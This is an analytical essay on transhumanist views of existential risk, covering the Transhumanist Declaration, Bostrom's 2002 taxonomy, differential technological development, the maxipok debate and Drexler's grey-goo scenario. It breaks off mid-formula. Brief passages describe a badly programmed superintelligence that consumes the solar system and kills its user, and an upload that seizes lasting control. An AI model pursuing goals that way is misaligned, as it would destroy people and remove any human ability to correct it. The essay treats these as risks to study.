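# Existential Risk from Technology in Transhumanist Thought, and the Argument over Research Priorities

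## What transhumanists claim about technology, extinction and research

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, disease and restricted intelligence. Its adherents hope that humans or their descendants will eventually become posthuman, with capacities far beyond those of any present human. The technologies they discuss range from genetic screening of embryos, which clinics already offer, to hypothetical ones such as machines that build objects atom by atom or the transfer of a human mind to a computer. Many transhumanists also believe that some of these technologies could wipe out humanity. From these two beliefs they conclude that survival may depend on which discoveries scientists make first, and so on which research governments, companies and foundations fund.

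### The movement and its factions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that the biologist Julian Huxley appears to have been the first to use the word "transhumanism", in 1957. People were already arguing about the dangers of technology in the 1920s. In 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane published *Daedalus*, an essay predicting that control over genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter. A year later Bertrand Russell published *Icarus*, in which he argued that without more kindliness in the world, technological power would mainly increase people's ability to harm one another.

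The organised movement dates from 1988, when Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine. They founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, and their principles included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism". In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) presented extropianism as one "brand" of transhumanism among others. Extropianism had a libertarian flavour at first, which More later toned down. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the Institute's email list in the mid-1990s.

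Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian thinker, founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted an organisation that was open to transhumanists of all political views and that academics would take seriously. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. The association is now called Humanity+, according to the online *Timeline of transhumanism*.

Transhumanists disagree about politics and about danger, and the two disagreements do not divide them in quite the same way. The sociologist James Hughes contrasted extropian transhumanism with a "democratic transhumanism" that gives government a much larger role in regulating new technologies and spreading their benefits. In *What is Technoprogressivism?*, Hughes (2014) published a joint statement in the same spirit, which warns that emerging technologies "could make things dramatically better or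 worse". On danger, Bostrom names three people who have made reducing the risk of final disaster a central concern: Eric Drexler, who wrote the first book on molecular manufacturing; Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent scholar working to make artificial intelligence safe; and himself.

Max More has described transhumanism as, among other things, the study of the promises and potential dangers of enhancement technologies. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* objects that this description understates the movement's faith in a net benefit, and that an inquiry which found the dangers greater would contradict its ideology. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) denies that transhumanism entails technological optimism, and points out that transhumanists acknowledge risks up to the extinction of intelligent life. Both sides have a point. Someone who concluded that enhancement as a whole was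 not worth its dangers would no longer be a transhumanist, but a transhumanist can hold that a particular technology is too dangerous to build now, or that another has to come first. The argument about research priorities only requires that transhumanists can hold views of this second kind.

### Existential risk

Transhumanists take their term for the worst outcomes, "existential risk", from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined a risk as existential if the worst case could "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He also sorted such disasters into classes and estimated their combined probability.

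The example of a totalitarian state that conquers the world shows how an existential catastrophe differs from other global disasters and from extinction. If the state collapses after ten years, the episode is horrific and may be the end of the groups it persecutes, but humanity can recover. Bostrom uses a similar case, a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, to illustrate a global disaster that is not existential. If the rulers have surveillance and weapons so good that nobody can ever overthrow them, the result is an existential catastrophe because the loss is permanent, even though humanity survives and its population could grow. If the rulers instead release a weapon that kills every human being, the result is extinction. This is also an existential catastrophe unless some other intelligent life of earthly origin carries on in humanity's place.

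The difference between extinction risk and existential risk matters to transhumanists. Extinction risk, in the narrow sense, is the risk that no humans survive. If the last humans turned themselves into posthumans, the human species would be gone, but Earth-originating intelligent life would continue, so this would not be a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Critics and defenders also dispute what "potential" covers in that definition, because on one reading a peaceful, healthy humanity that never became posthuman would count as a disaster.

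### Articles 3, 4 and 5 of the Transhumanist Declaration

*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) is the closest thing the movement has to an agreed platform. Twenty-two people, including More, Pearce and Bostrom, wrote it to set out what they held in common. Others revised the text over the years, and the board of Humanity+ adopted a version with eight articles in March 2009. Three of the articles concern danger and research.

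Article 3 acknowledges "serious risks, especially from the misuse of new technologies", and says humanity could realistically lose most or all of what it values. It describes some of the scenarios as drastic and others as subtle, which roughly matches the two halves of Bostrom's definition. It gives no probabilities. The emphasis on misuse fits a terrorist with a virus much better than a laboratory accident or a machine that does harm nobody intended. The word "especially" allows for those cases, but the article does not describe them.

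In article 4, the drafters ask for research into these prospects, for careful deliberation on "how best to reduce risks and expedite beneficial applications", and for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity Plus and the Transhumanist Declaration* treats the article as a commitment to study and deliberate together, and presents the association as one of the forums the drafters call for. The drafters do not allow for dual use, where the same knowledge or tools serve both beneficial and destructive ends. Dual use makes it hard to reduce risks and expedite benefits at the same time. The drafters also do not specify who would make the responsible decisions. An extropian and a follower of Hughes could both sign the article and then disagree about every regulation proposed under it.

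In Article 5, Baily and colleagues say four aims should be "pursued as urgent priorities, and heavily funded": reducing existential risks, developing means to preserve life and health, relieving grave suffering, and improving human foresight and wisdom.

The emphasis on catastrophe grew over time. Bostrom (1998) circulated a seven-point draft for comment on 27 March 1998, in *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*. Twelve days later, in *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom (1998) announced a version that would "have to do for now". The March draft is therefore evidence of the drafters' thinking that spring, but its wording may differ from the April text. It states that it would be tragic if "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions" kept the benefits from arriving. It then gives disaster one sentence, which states that it would also be tragic if intelligent life went extinct through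 a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. Another point is that people have a better chance of turning new technology to their advantage if they are open to it than if they try to ban it. The draft does not call for funding to reduce risk.

By 2009 the balanced pair and the point about bans were gone. Risk now had its own article, and reducing it came first on the funding list. It was called "existential risk", a term Bostrom had introduced only in 2002. The feared outcomes now included the loss of most of what people value, as well as extinction. On this evidence, the movement's official position moved closer to the views of those who worried about disaster, at least on paper.

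The 2009 text still gives no guidance for cases where the four priorities compete. Some conflicts are only about budgets. A laboratory working on ageing and a group designing defences against engineered viruses may apply for the same grant, and a larger fund would satisfy both. Conflicts over speed are harder because more funding cannot settle them. Faster progress in biology brings life-extending treatments sooner, but it may also enable a small group to build a lethal pathogen sooner. Article 4 recommends careful deliberation, which is a procedure for reaching an answer, but does not provide one.

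In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom ranks global security first, calling it "the most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement of the transhumanist project", because extinction would prevent the project from achieving anything. He also makes a strong argument for speed. About 150,000 people die every day without access to the technologies transhumanists hope for, so he concludes that, other things being equal, development should move as quickly as possible. That condition reconciles the two claims, since security takes priority when faster development would raise existential risk.

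It is less clear how far other goals should give way to reducing existential risk. Bostrom writes that humanity must avoid existential catastrophe "at any cost", which taken literally would justify any delay for the smallest gain in safety. He also writes that exploration of posthuman life should not impose "unacceptable" existential risks, which implies that some are acceptable. The two rules would lead to different decisions about research funding. The Humanity+ board adopted the Declaration, with its unranked list of priorities, six years after Bostrom published his ranking. A transhumanist can therefore put a cure for ageing first without contradicting the Declaration, although this departs from Bostrom's ranking.

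### The common argument

Transhumanists who worry about extinction have made separate cases about nanotechnology, engineered pathogens and superintelligence (a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field). Most of the cases follow the same course:

1. A new technology can cause a disaster that nobody can reverse.
2. Bans on that technology will not hold.
3. People can nevertheless influence the order in which discoveries arrive.
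4. Research on protection takes time, and few people are doing it.
5. A wrong allocation of research could therefore be fatal, because the danger may arrive before the defence.

The policy that goes with this argument is differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that defences arrive first.

Steps 1 to 4 are mainly empirical. Physicists, biologists and computer scientists can investigate whether a technology is feasible and whether survivors of its worst effects could rebuild. Step 1 requires a value judgement only if the hypothetical disaster leaves people alive, because someone must then judge that their remaining life is a drastic loss. Step 4 combines a measurable fact, how much money and labour goes into protection, with the judgement that this is too little.

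Step 2 came to prominence after the computer scientist Bill Joy called in 2000 for relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up dangerous lines of research. Bostrom summarises the replies: bans are unrealistic, they would deprive people of great benefits, and they might increase the risk by pushing development underground or into less hesitant countries. The first and third replies are predictions, and the history of arms control and research moratoria is relevant to them. The second is a value judgement, which may be a good reason not to want a ban but does not show that a ban would fail.

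Steps 2 and 3 are also in tension. If no prohibition can stop research, it is hard to see how anyone could change its order. *Democratising Risk* accuses the dominant approach to existential risk of an apparent technological determinism, roughly the belief that technology advances along a set course whatever societies decide, and the strongest form of step 2 is open to that charge. A weaker form avoids it by accepting that bans may fail to stop research and still delay it. A ten-year delay matters a great deal if a defence takes eight years to build. Funders can also speed up the defence without slowing anyone else down. But anyone who adopts the weaker form can no longer easily dismiss Joy, because a ban that delays a technology is itself a way to change the order of discoveries.

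Step 5 follows from the others as a statement of what *could* happen, but it does not yet give a reason to put protective research ahead of medicine or poverty relief. That requires a further empirical estimate of how much a given effort would reduce the danger, and a value judgement about how bad extinction would be. Bostrom acknowledges this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He argues that many theories of value give even fairly small reductions in existential risk an enormous expected value (value weighted by probability). On this basis he defends a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster.

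The choice of moral theory can reverse the verdict on whether to delay technology to reduce the risk of extinction. For example, a hypothetical one-year pause might cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point but also delay by a year treatments that could prevent every death. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would die because of the delay. Among the six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote *Transhumanist Values*, the lower risk would save six million on average. On a person-affecting view, which here counts only what happens to people already alive, the pause would therefore do more harm than good. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people who would otherwise never exist, and if the future could hold enough of them, the pause would easily be justified. The Declaration does not decide between the two views. Article 6 mentions responsibilities towards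 generations that "will exist in the future", which leaves open whether it covers generations that extinction would prevent from existing.

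## Bostrom's 2002 survey of existential risks

Nick Bostrom presented an early version of *Existential Risks* in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, and published the paper the following year. He wanted other researchers to take up the subject, and complained that scholars had produced more work on the life of the dung fly than on existential risks. *Existential Risks* classifies possible disasters, gives a rough judgement of their combined probability and proposes policies.

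### Scope and intensity

Bostrom first sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, meaning how badly each person would suffer. Scope has three levels and intensity has two, which gives six kinds of risk. People can recover from an "endurable" harm or find ways to live with it, whereas a "terminal" harm kills them or cripples them for good. Existential risks are those that are global in scope and terminal in intensity.

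| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential disaster |

A third dimension is probability, by which Bostrom means the best estimate anyone can currently make. A disaster can therefore count as an existential risk even if physicists later prove it impossible. His example is the first atomic explosion, which he calls the first man-made existential risk because some people worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened. The definition suits people who have to make decisions before they know whether a disaster is possible. It also allows the list of existential risks to grow or shrink as people learn more, even if the actual danger stays the same.

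### Why ordinary risk management fails

Societies have learned to handle car accidents, epidemics and poisonous foods by trial and error. People die, and the survivors work out what went wrong and change their habits or laws. An extinction would leave no survivors to do this, so people would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it without ever having seen an example. Bostrom thinks they are badly equipped for that. He doubts that humanity faced any significant existential risk before the mid-twentieth century, apart from asteroid and comet impacts. People have therefore not developed, through evolution or culture, a fear of such risks in proportion to their size.

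Safety from extinction is also a global public good: everyone benefits from it, whether or not they helped pay for it. If one country builds a system to deflect asteroids, it protects all the others too, so each country has a reason to let others pay. Markets may therefore supply too little protection. Bostrom adds that the harm of extinction is even greater if we count the welfare of future generations, and how much greater depends on how steeply we discount future benefits.

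The point about trial and error is too strong for some of the risks Bostrom lists. He concedes in a note that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of large ones. He also expects measures that contain ordinary epidemics, such as disease monitoring, stockpiles of antidotes and quarantine rehearsals, to reduce the danger from the worst pandemics, so health officials can learn something from smaller outbreaks. The point holds best for risks where the first serious failure would also be the last, which he believes is true of self-replicating machines that can survive in the wild.

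### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

*Existential Risks* divides existential disasters into four classes, whose names come partly from a poem by T. S. Eliot. One class, bangs, consists of sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, in which intelligent life goes extinct. An example is a terrorist releasing an engineered virus that kills everyone.

A crunch leaves people alive but permanently prevents them from becoming posthuman. For example, if a war destroyed modern industry, the survivors might be unable to rebuild present technology because earlier generations had already used up the most accessible coal, oil and ores. They would have a better chance if much technical knowledge survived.

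In a shriek, some form of posthuman life appears, but it is a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. Bostrom imagines that engineers transfer one person's mind to a computer before anyone has built human-level artificial intelligence. This "upload" makes itself smarter, and each improvement makes the next one easier. If this happens fast enough, the upload could gain the power to stop anyone else from following, and the future would reflect one selfish person's wishes.

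In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses the things people value. Bostrom's main example begins with uploads and intelligent machines that can copy themselves almost instantly, and so evolve far faster than animals do. Those that devote all their resources to competing would crowd out the "hobbyists", which spend some of theirs on activities that people value but that bring no competitive advantage. The winners might not be conscious. Bostrom suspects that only a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, could prevent this. The singleton could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and it could, for instance, tax the non-hobbyists.

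Bostrom considers a crunch much less probable than a bang and thinks shrieks have substantial probability. He wants long-term planners to take evolutionary whimpers seriously, but he is content to leave hostile aliens, another whimper on his list, to later generations.

Whether an outcome counts as a shriek depends on what one considers desirable. If a good future has to include most people now alive, even a smooth transition to posthumanity would be an existential disaster if it took eighty years, because nearly all of them would die before it was complete. Bostrom raises this possibility but does not settle it. The same disagreement between person-affecting and impersonal views makes it hard to judge a pause in research.

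### The ranking of bangs

Bostrom orders the bangs roughly by how likely he thinks each one is to cause extinction. He offers the order as a basis for discussion and makes no firm claim for it:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. Shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity is living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. Genetically engineered biological agent
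6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters, for example in a particle accelerator
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom ranks deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first because he expects a destructive self-replicating machine to be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it. Its makers would not need rare isotopes or a large factory, so governments would struggle to find them. Even if defences were developed first, rival states might enter an arms race in which each side gained by striking early. He ranks accidents with nanotechnology lower because engineers could make the machines dependent on a chemical that does not exist in nature, or avoid self-replication.

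Bostrom counts all-out nuclear war as an existential risk because nobody can be sure that it would not kill everyone, though he does not claim that it would. He points out that scientists had a poor understanding of the climatic effects of such a war and that future arsenals might exceed those of the Cold War.

Bostrom's example of a badly programmed superintelligence is a machine that, given a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He classes this as a bang, which he defines as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, but it fits awkwardly there because the machine would itself be an intelligence that originated on Earth. The example better fits the other half of his definition of existential risk, the permanent and drastic loss of potential, and he also lists flawed superintelligence among the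 shrieks.

Bostrom ranked very different kinds of hazard against each other. Astronomers could estimate that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years. Nobody had built a molecular assembler or a superintelligence, so he had to rank those by argument alone. The order shows which dangers he took most seriously in 2002, and why.

### The 25 per cent estimate

*Existential Risks* describes two ways to estimate the total probability of an existential disaster. The direct way is to list everything that could go wrong, give each item a probability and add them up. Bostrom lists the risks in a rough order but gives no individual probabilities, so he does not add them up. The indirect way is to look for general facts that limit the answer without requiring guesses about particular technologies.

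One such fact is that nobody has seen any sign of extraterrestrial life. Some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must therefore be extremely improbable. The economist Robin Hanson named this step the Great Filter. If it lies ahead of humanity, the outlook is bad. Bostrom thinks it could just as well lie in the past, perhaps at the appearance of the first organic self-replicators, and he concludes that we can learn little from the argument about humanity's chances. Finding independently evolved life on another planet would make him more pessimistic.

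He also warns against taking comfort from humanity's long survival. Even if disasters sterilise most planets like the Earth, any observers will find themselves on one that escaped. Supporters of the related Doomsday argument treat each person as a random sample from everyone who will ever live. People alive now would be surprisingly early if vast numbers were still to come, so these supporters infer that extinction is probably nearer than people think. Bostrom believes that some of the argument's conditions do not actually hold, and he does not rely on it.

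Bostrom's simulation argument gives him more reason for pessimism. He argues that anyone who denies that they live in a simulation must accept either that humanity will almost certainly never reach the posthuman stage or that almost no posthuman civilisation contains individuals who run many simulations of their ancestors. He also suspects that people find sudden extinction far-fetched because it makes a poor film, but he calls the research on how people misjudge risks ambiguous.

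Bostrom writes that, in his "subjective opinion", putting the probability of existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided", and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. This is an informed judgement. No calculation from the considerations he reviews gives 25% rather than 10% or 50%, and he gives little weight to several of them. Nor could anyone test the figure as they would a weather forecaster's predictions. Bostrom remarks in a note that betting on human extinction would be foolish, since the winner could never collect.

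The estimate also has no time limit. An annual risk of about 1 in 350 adds up to 25% over a century, but over ten thousand years an annual risk of about 1 in 35,000 is enough. The estimate covers all four classes of risk, including futures in which humanity survives forever without becoming posthuman, so comparing it with someone else's estimate of extinction in this century is a mistake. Bostrom's case for more research does not depend on the exact number, since he thinks that even 1% would deserve very serious attention.

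### Verdoux's count of risk categories

In *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (2009), Philippe Verdoux tries to use Bostrom's survey to show how much the danger has grown. Bostrom lists eleven bangs, five crunches, four shrieks and three whimpers, 23 categories in all. Verdoux compares these with the one or two categories that existed before 1945 and concludes that technology will have multiplied the number of categories by 12 to 23 between 1945 and 2045. He infers that the probability of an existential disaster has also increased significantly. He admits that more categories need not make a disaster more likely, but he considers it reasonable to assume that they do.

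The comparison of two earlier risks with 23 current ones uses different standards. Bostrom said that asteroids and comets were probably the only *significant* existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, but his list of 23 includes several that he considers insignificant or remote. Some of these, such as natural disease, hostile aliens and a permanent halt in technological progress, were already possible in 1900, so a count of every conceivable risk in that year would come to far more than two.

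The total also depends on how finely the list divides the risks. Nanotechnology appears twice among the bangs, once for deliberate misuse and once for accidents. Superintelligence appears as both a bang and a shriek. A repressive world government can cause either a crunch or a shriek, and each class has its own entry for "something unforeseen". Merging these entries would lower the total, and listing viruses and bacteria separately would raise it, but neither would change the actual risk.

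Even a perfect list of existential risks would not give the overall probability of disaster, which depends on how likely each risk is. If the risks are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance that at least one disaster occurs is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A world with a single 10% risk is therefore in more danger than a world with 23 risks of 0.1% each, which together come to about 2.3%. New technology can also reduce an old risk while adding a new one. Rockets and nuclear bombs made nuclear war possible, but Bostrom thinks they would also give humanity a good chance of diverting an asteroid.

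Verdoux is probably right that existential risk has risen since 1945. Large asteroids strike so rarely that nuclear weapons alone make this plausible. But that argument depends on how large one new danger is, so it would be just as strong if Bostrom had listed only two risks.

Verdoux also sees a rising trend in a series of expert estimates. He begins with the rarity of asteroid impacts and President Kennedy's remark that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between a third and a half. He then cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave a 30% chance of extinction within 500 years, Bostrom's 25%, and the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% for this century. But Kennedy was talking about a war, which people might have survived. Leslie, Bostrom and Rees all published their forecasts between 1996 and 2004, so the differences reflect disagreement among them more than any change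 in the world. Leslie's figure comes to about 7% per century if the risk is constant. Verdoux reports Bostrom's 25% as the chance of self-annihilation in the next hundred years, but that time limit does not appear in the 2002 paper. He does warn that people who believe extinction is likely may be more inclined to write books about it.

From these trends Verdoux develops the idea of an "existential risk singularity", a future point at which new existential risks appear so quickly that they rupture human history. His deductive argument is that the gravest risks come mainly from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which transhumanists say are advancing exponentially, so these risks are growing exponentially too. This does not follow, because a danger need not grow in proportion to the technology it comes from. A probability also cannot grow exponentially for long. If it starts at 1% and doubles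 every decade, it passes 100% within seventy years. Verdoux grants that defensive technologies will probably accelerate as well, so much depends on whether they arrive in time.

### Differential technological development

Bostrom thinks it is probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent governments and limited surveillance, and some technologies require no rare materials or large plants that inspectors could look for. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a few violations do little damage, but a single violation could be fatal if the ban is on machines that replicate in the wild.

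Governments and funders can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. *Existential Risks* therefore introduces differential technological development instead of bans that would fail. In biology, Bostrom would speed up work on vaccines, antiviral and antibacterial drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delay biological weapons and the means of spreading them for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he wants defences in place before many independent powers can attack.

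Bostrom treats work that helps attackers and defenders equally as neutral, except when "countries we identify as responsible" do it. He counts that as an advantage because it increases their lead over potential enemies. This exception is a weak point in the policy because every government considers itself responsible, and if rivals all applied the exception to themselves, they would produce the kind of arms race Bostrom fears.

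Bostrom singles out superintelligence as a technology to promote. He accepts that it is dangerous, but argues that humanity will have to face its dangers eventually. If superintelligence came early, it could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences. Nanotechnology, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allows is that nanotechnology would make it much easier to upload human minds, which matters if uploading is a better route to superintelligence than artificial intelligence.

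The argument works only if superintelligence is not much more dangerous early than late. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that a successful superintelligence would remove the risk from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has a 90% chance of survival. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. But if hurrying doubles the risk from superintelligence to 20%, because its makers have had less time to learn how to set its goals, the chance of surviving with superintelligence first falls to 80%, slightly below the 81% for nanotechnology first. Bostrom's remark that the dangers are unavoidable does not establish whether hurrying would raise the risk that much.

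Verdoux objects that differential development offers some protection only against dangers that people can anticipate. Lead in petrol and the pesticide DDT had harmful effects that nobody intended, and he thinks "something unforeseen" is probably the most worrying category on Bostrom's list. Bostrom's proposals partly answer this objection, because he also wants to promote technologies that help against many threats at once, including intelligence enhancement, information technology and surveillance. A society that thinks more clearly may notice an unexpected danger sooner. Bostrom acknowledges that malicious people could use intelligence enhancement and that dictators could use surveillance.

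### Force as a last resort

Bostrom also considers what should happen if a dangerous technology arrives before a defence against it. In his example, a leading laboratory has just built a general-purpose molecular assembler. Experts can predict that destructive replicators will be much easier to make than a reliable defence. Designs for the replicators may already be on the internet, and other laboratories are close behind. He thinks the only option is to stop the assembler from spreading until defences are ready. He hopes most countries would agree to temporary limits on its use and to thorough monitoring. For the others, he proposes persuasion and, if that fails, the threat or use of force.

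Bostrom regards a country's decision to press ahead without adequate regulation as itself an act of aggression, because it endangers everyone else. In such an extreme case, he argues, preventing extinction overrides the usual moral prohibition on violating sovereignty. Any attack should use no more force than necessary, and he suggests that it may be right to compensate the population afterwards. He wants people to debate this in advance, because democracies would otherwise find it hard to act before a disaster.

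The conclusion is hard to avoid if one accepts every detail of the example, but real governments would not know those details. They would have to act on disputed forecasts about what another country's scientists might build, and Bostrom's definition of an existential risk requires only a subjective probability. Attackers would also have trouble finding their targets because the technology needs no large, conspicuous factories, which is also why he expects bans to be evaded. And an attack on a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war, which he ranks second among the bangs.

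### Maxipok and its critics

Bostrom's last proposal in *Existential Risks* is maxipok, a rule of thumb to maximise the chance of an "okay outcome", meaning one without an existential disaster. He intends it for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, and he says there are other moral objectives.

Bostrom contrasts maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is the best. Whatever anyone does, the worst possible result includes extinction, because some risks are beyond human control. For example, a vacuum collapse that began in a distant galaxy a billion years ago might reach the Earth at any moment. Under maximin, people should therefore choose whatever would be most enjoyable if the end were near. Maxipok avoids this absurd conclusion because it takes account of how likely each outcome is. Later critics have focused on its failure to distinguish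 between one okay outcome and another.

The philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi make the main criticism in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). In their central example, terrorists can make bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable. Under maxipok, the world's governments should create this world government, but MacAskill and Assadi think this would be the worse choice.

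Their general formula shows why. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if nothing changes and K₀ the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, and let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities after some action. If a catastrophic future has no value, the action changes expected value by (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀). MacAskill and Assadi call the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact. With K₀ set at 100, the world government's existential impact is 0.01 × 100, or 1, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5, for a total of −4. If the world government instead made the future less than 1% worse, the total would be positive and creating it would be the better choice.

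Trajectory impact could be ignored if nearly all futures were either almost worthless or almost equally good, and no action could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it. The first is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually converge on something close to the best. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. The second is that value has a low ceiling, so any happy and peaceful society comes close to it. They reply that badness appears to have no floor, so futures could still differ greatly in how bad they are. They remain agnostic about the third argument, that the best use of resources is so much better than the rest that everything else is negligible.

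They also think different groups may end up controlling different shares of space, with some using their resources well and others badly, which would make intermediate outcomes likely. A commenter on their forum summary, *Against Maxipok*, pointed out that this depends on the number of groups. If there were very many, good and bad uses would average out to about the same total in most futures, so avoiding extinction before space was divided would again matter most.

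Cotton-Barratt makes a more basic reply in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objecting that maxipok is a heuristic and so cannot be false. He thinks it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might adopt. In the discussion of *Against Maxipok*, he also defends a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suspects that most arrangements that could lock in a worse future would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. If he is right, MacAskill and Assadi have found real exceptions to a rule that still works most of the time.

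The reply is fair to what Bostrom wrote in 2002, when he offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb. He went further in his later essay *Astronomical Waste*, arguing that for utilitarians who want the greatest total wellbeing and are neutral about risk, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". MacAskill and Assadi quote this argument in *Beyond Existential Risk*. Cotton-Barratt himself accepts, in the discussion of *Against Maxipok*, that some of Bostrom's writing supports a stronger version of the rule.

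Treating maxipok as a heuristic is less useful for choosing between particular policies, because several measures that Bostrom favours or contemplates resemble the world government in the example. Mass surveillance, pre-emptive war and a singleton might each make extinction less likely but life worse for the survivors. Judging these measures requires an estimate of both effects, and maxipok covers only the first. Another commenter defends the rule on practical grounds, arguing that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values should govern it afterwards.

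## Self-replicating nanotechnology

In 2002 Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among sudden disasters, and accidents with it sixth. Both fears go back to *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, the building of objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. The word "nanotechnology" now often refers to largely unrelated work in materials science and small-scale devices, according to notes of a conversation with Drexler published by the foundation Open Philanthropy (2015). Drexler's proposal is usually called "molecular manufacturing" or "atomically precise manufacturing".

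### The assembler and the replicator

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's description of his basic machine, the assembler. The assembler is a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a molecular tape, much as old computers read punched paper, and turns the bumps on it into arm movements. Conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm places each one on an unfinished structure, where a chemical reaction bonds it. Drexler assumed a million such steps per second. He thought this rate modest because some enzymes process almost a million molecules per second, and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human one can swing fifty million times as fast.

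To copy itself, an assembler needs energy, raw materials, a tape with the instructions for every part, and machinery to read the tape and process the chemicals. Drexler called the complete system a replicator. He estimated that its parts would total fewer than 150 million atoms, and assumed a billion to allow for error. Placing a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

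Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds. Each copy also builds copies, so the population doubles every period and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in that time. The first replicator working alone would make only 36 copies. If the atoms are mostly carbon, 69 billion replicators weigh about 1.4 milligrams. The population would reach a ton after roughly 66 doublings, a little over 18 hours, and half of that ton would appear in the last 17 minutes.

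Drexler's example is set in a bottle, where he noted that the chemicals would soon run out. He worried about replicators that could feed outside it. He warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Nanotechnologists called this the "grey goo" problem. Drexler feared that it could begin with a simple laboratory accident, and wrote that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers".

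### What limits the doubling

The arithmetic assumes that every replicator keeps working forever. Freitas and Merkle point out that real machines would wear out or suffer damage, and that their owners might switch them to other tasks. Food, energy and heat also limit replication, and Freitas (2000) made a first attempt to calculate these limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" is his word for eating the environment.

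Freitas first calculated how fast replicators could spread with almost no obstacles. He assumed a minimal replicator of 70 million atoms that copies itself in about 100 seconds, and a biosphere containing five trillion tonnes of living matter. Starting from one replicator, the population would use up all the carbon in the biosphere in a little over two hours. He then considered what would slow the replicators down.

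Replicators drifting on the wind from a single site would take three or four weeks to cover the Earth, but only about 40 minutes if released at a million evenly spaced sites. Distance would therefore slow an accidental release much more than a well-prepared attack.

Replicators that consumed living things would have trouble getting the right materials, because their composition would differ from that of their food. Living matter is rich in carbon, but the human body, which Freitas uses as his sample, is only about 0.2% sulphur, while the designs he examined contained 4% to 8%. A shortage of sulphur might make a replicator take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, unless its designers found a way to use less. Energy is more plentiful. The plants and animals on a square metre of land contain about ten times as much chemical energy as the land receives in sunlight on a cloudless day. But diamond-like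 machines store more energy than the tissue they would consume, so the replicators might be unable to turn all the carbon into copies. The rest could escape as carbon dioxide.

Freitas considered waste heat the tightest limit. The Earth can only get rid of extra heat by becoming hotter and radiating more into space. If the last doubling releases heat E, the shortest time it can take without pushing the Earth above temperature T is

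t = E / (AεσT⁴ − S)

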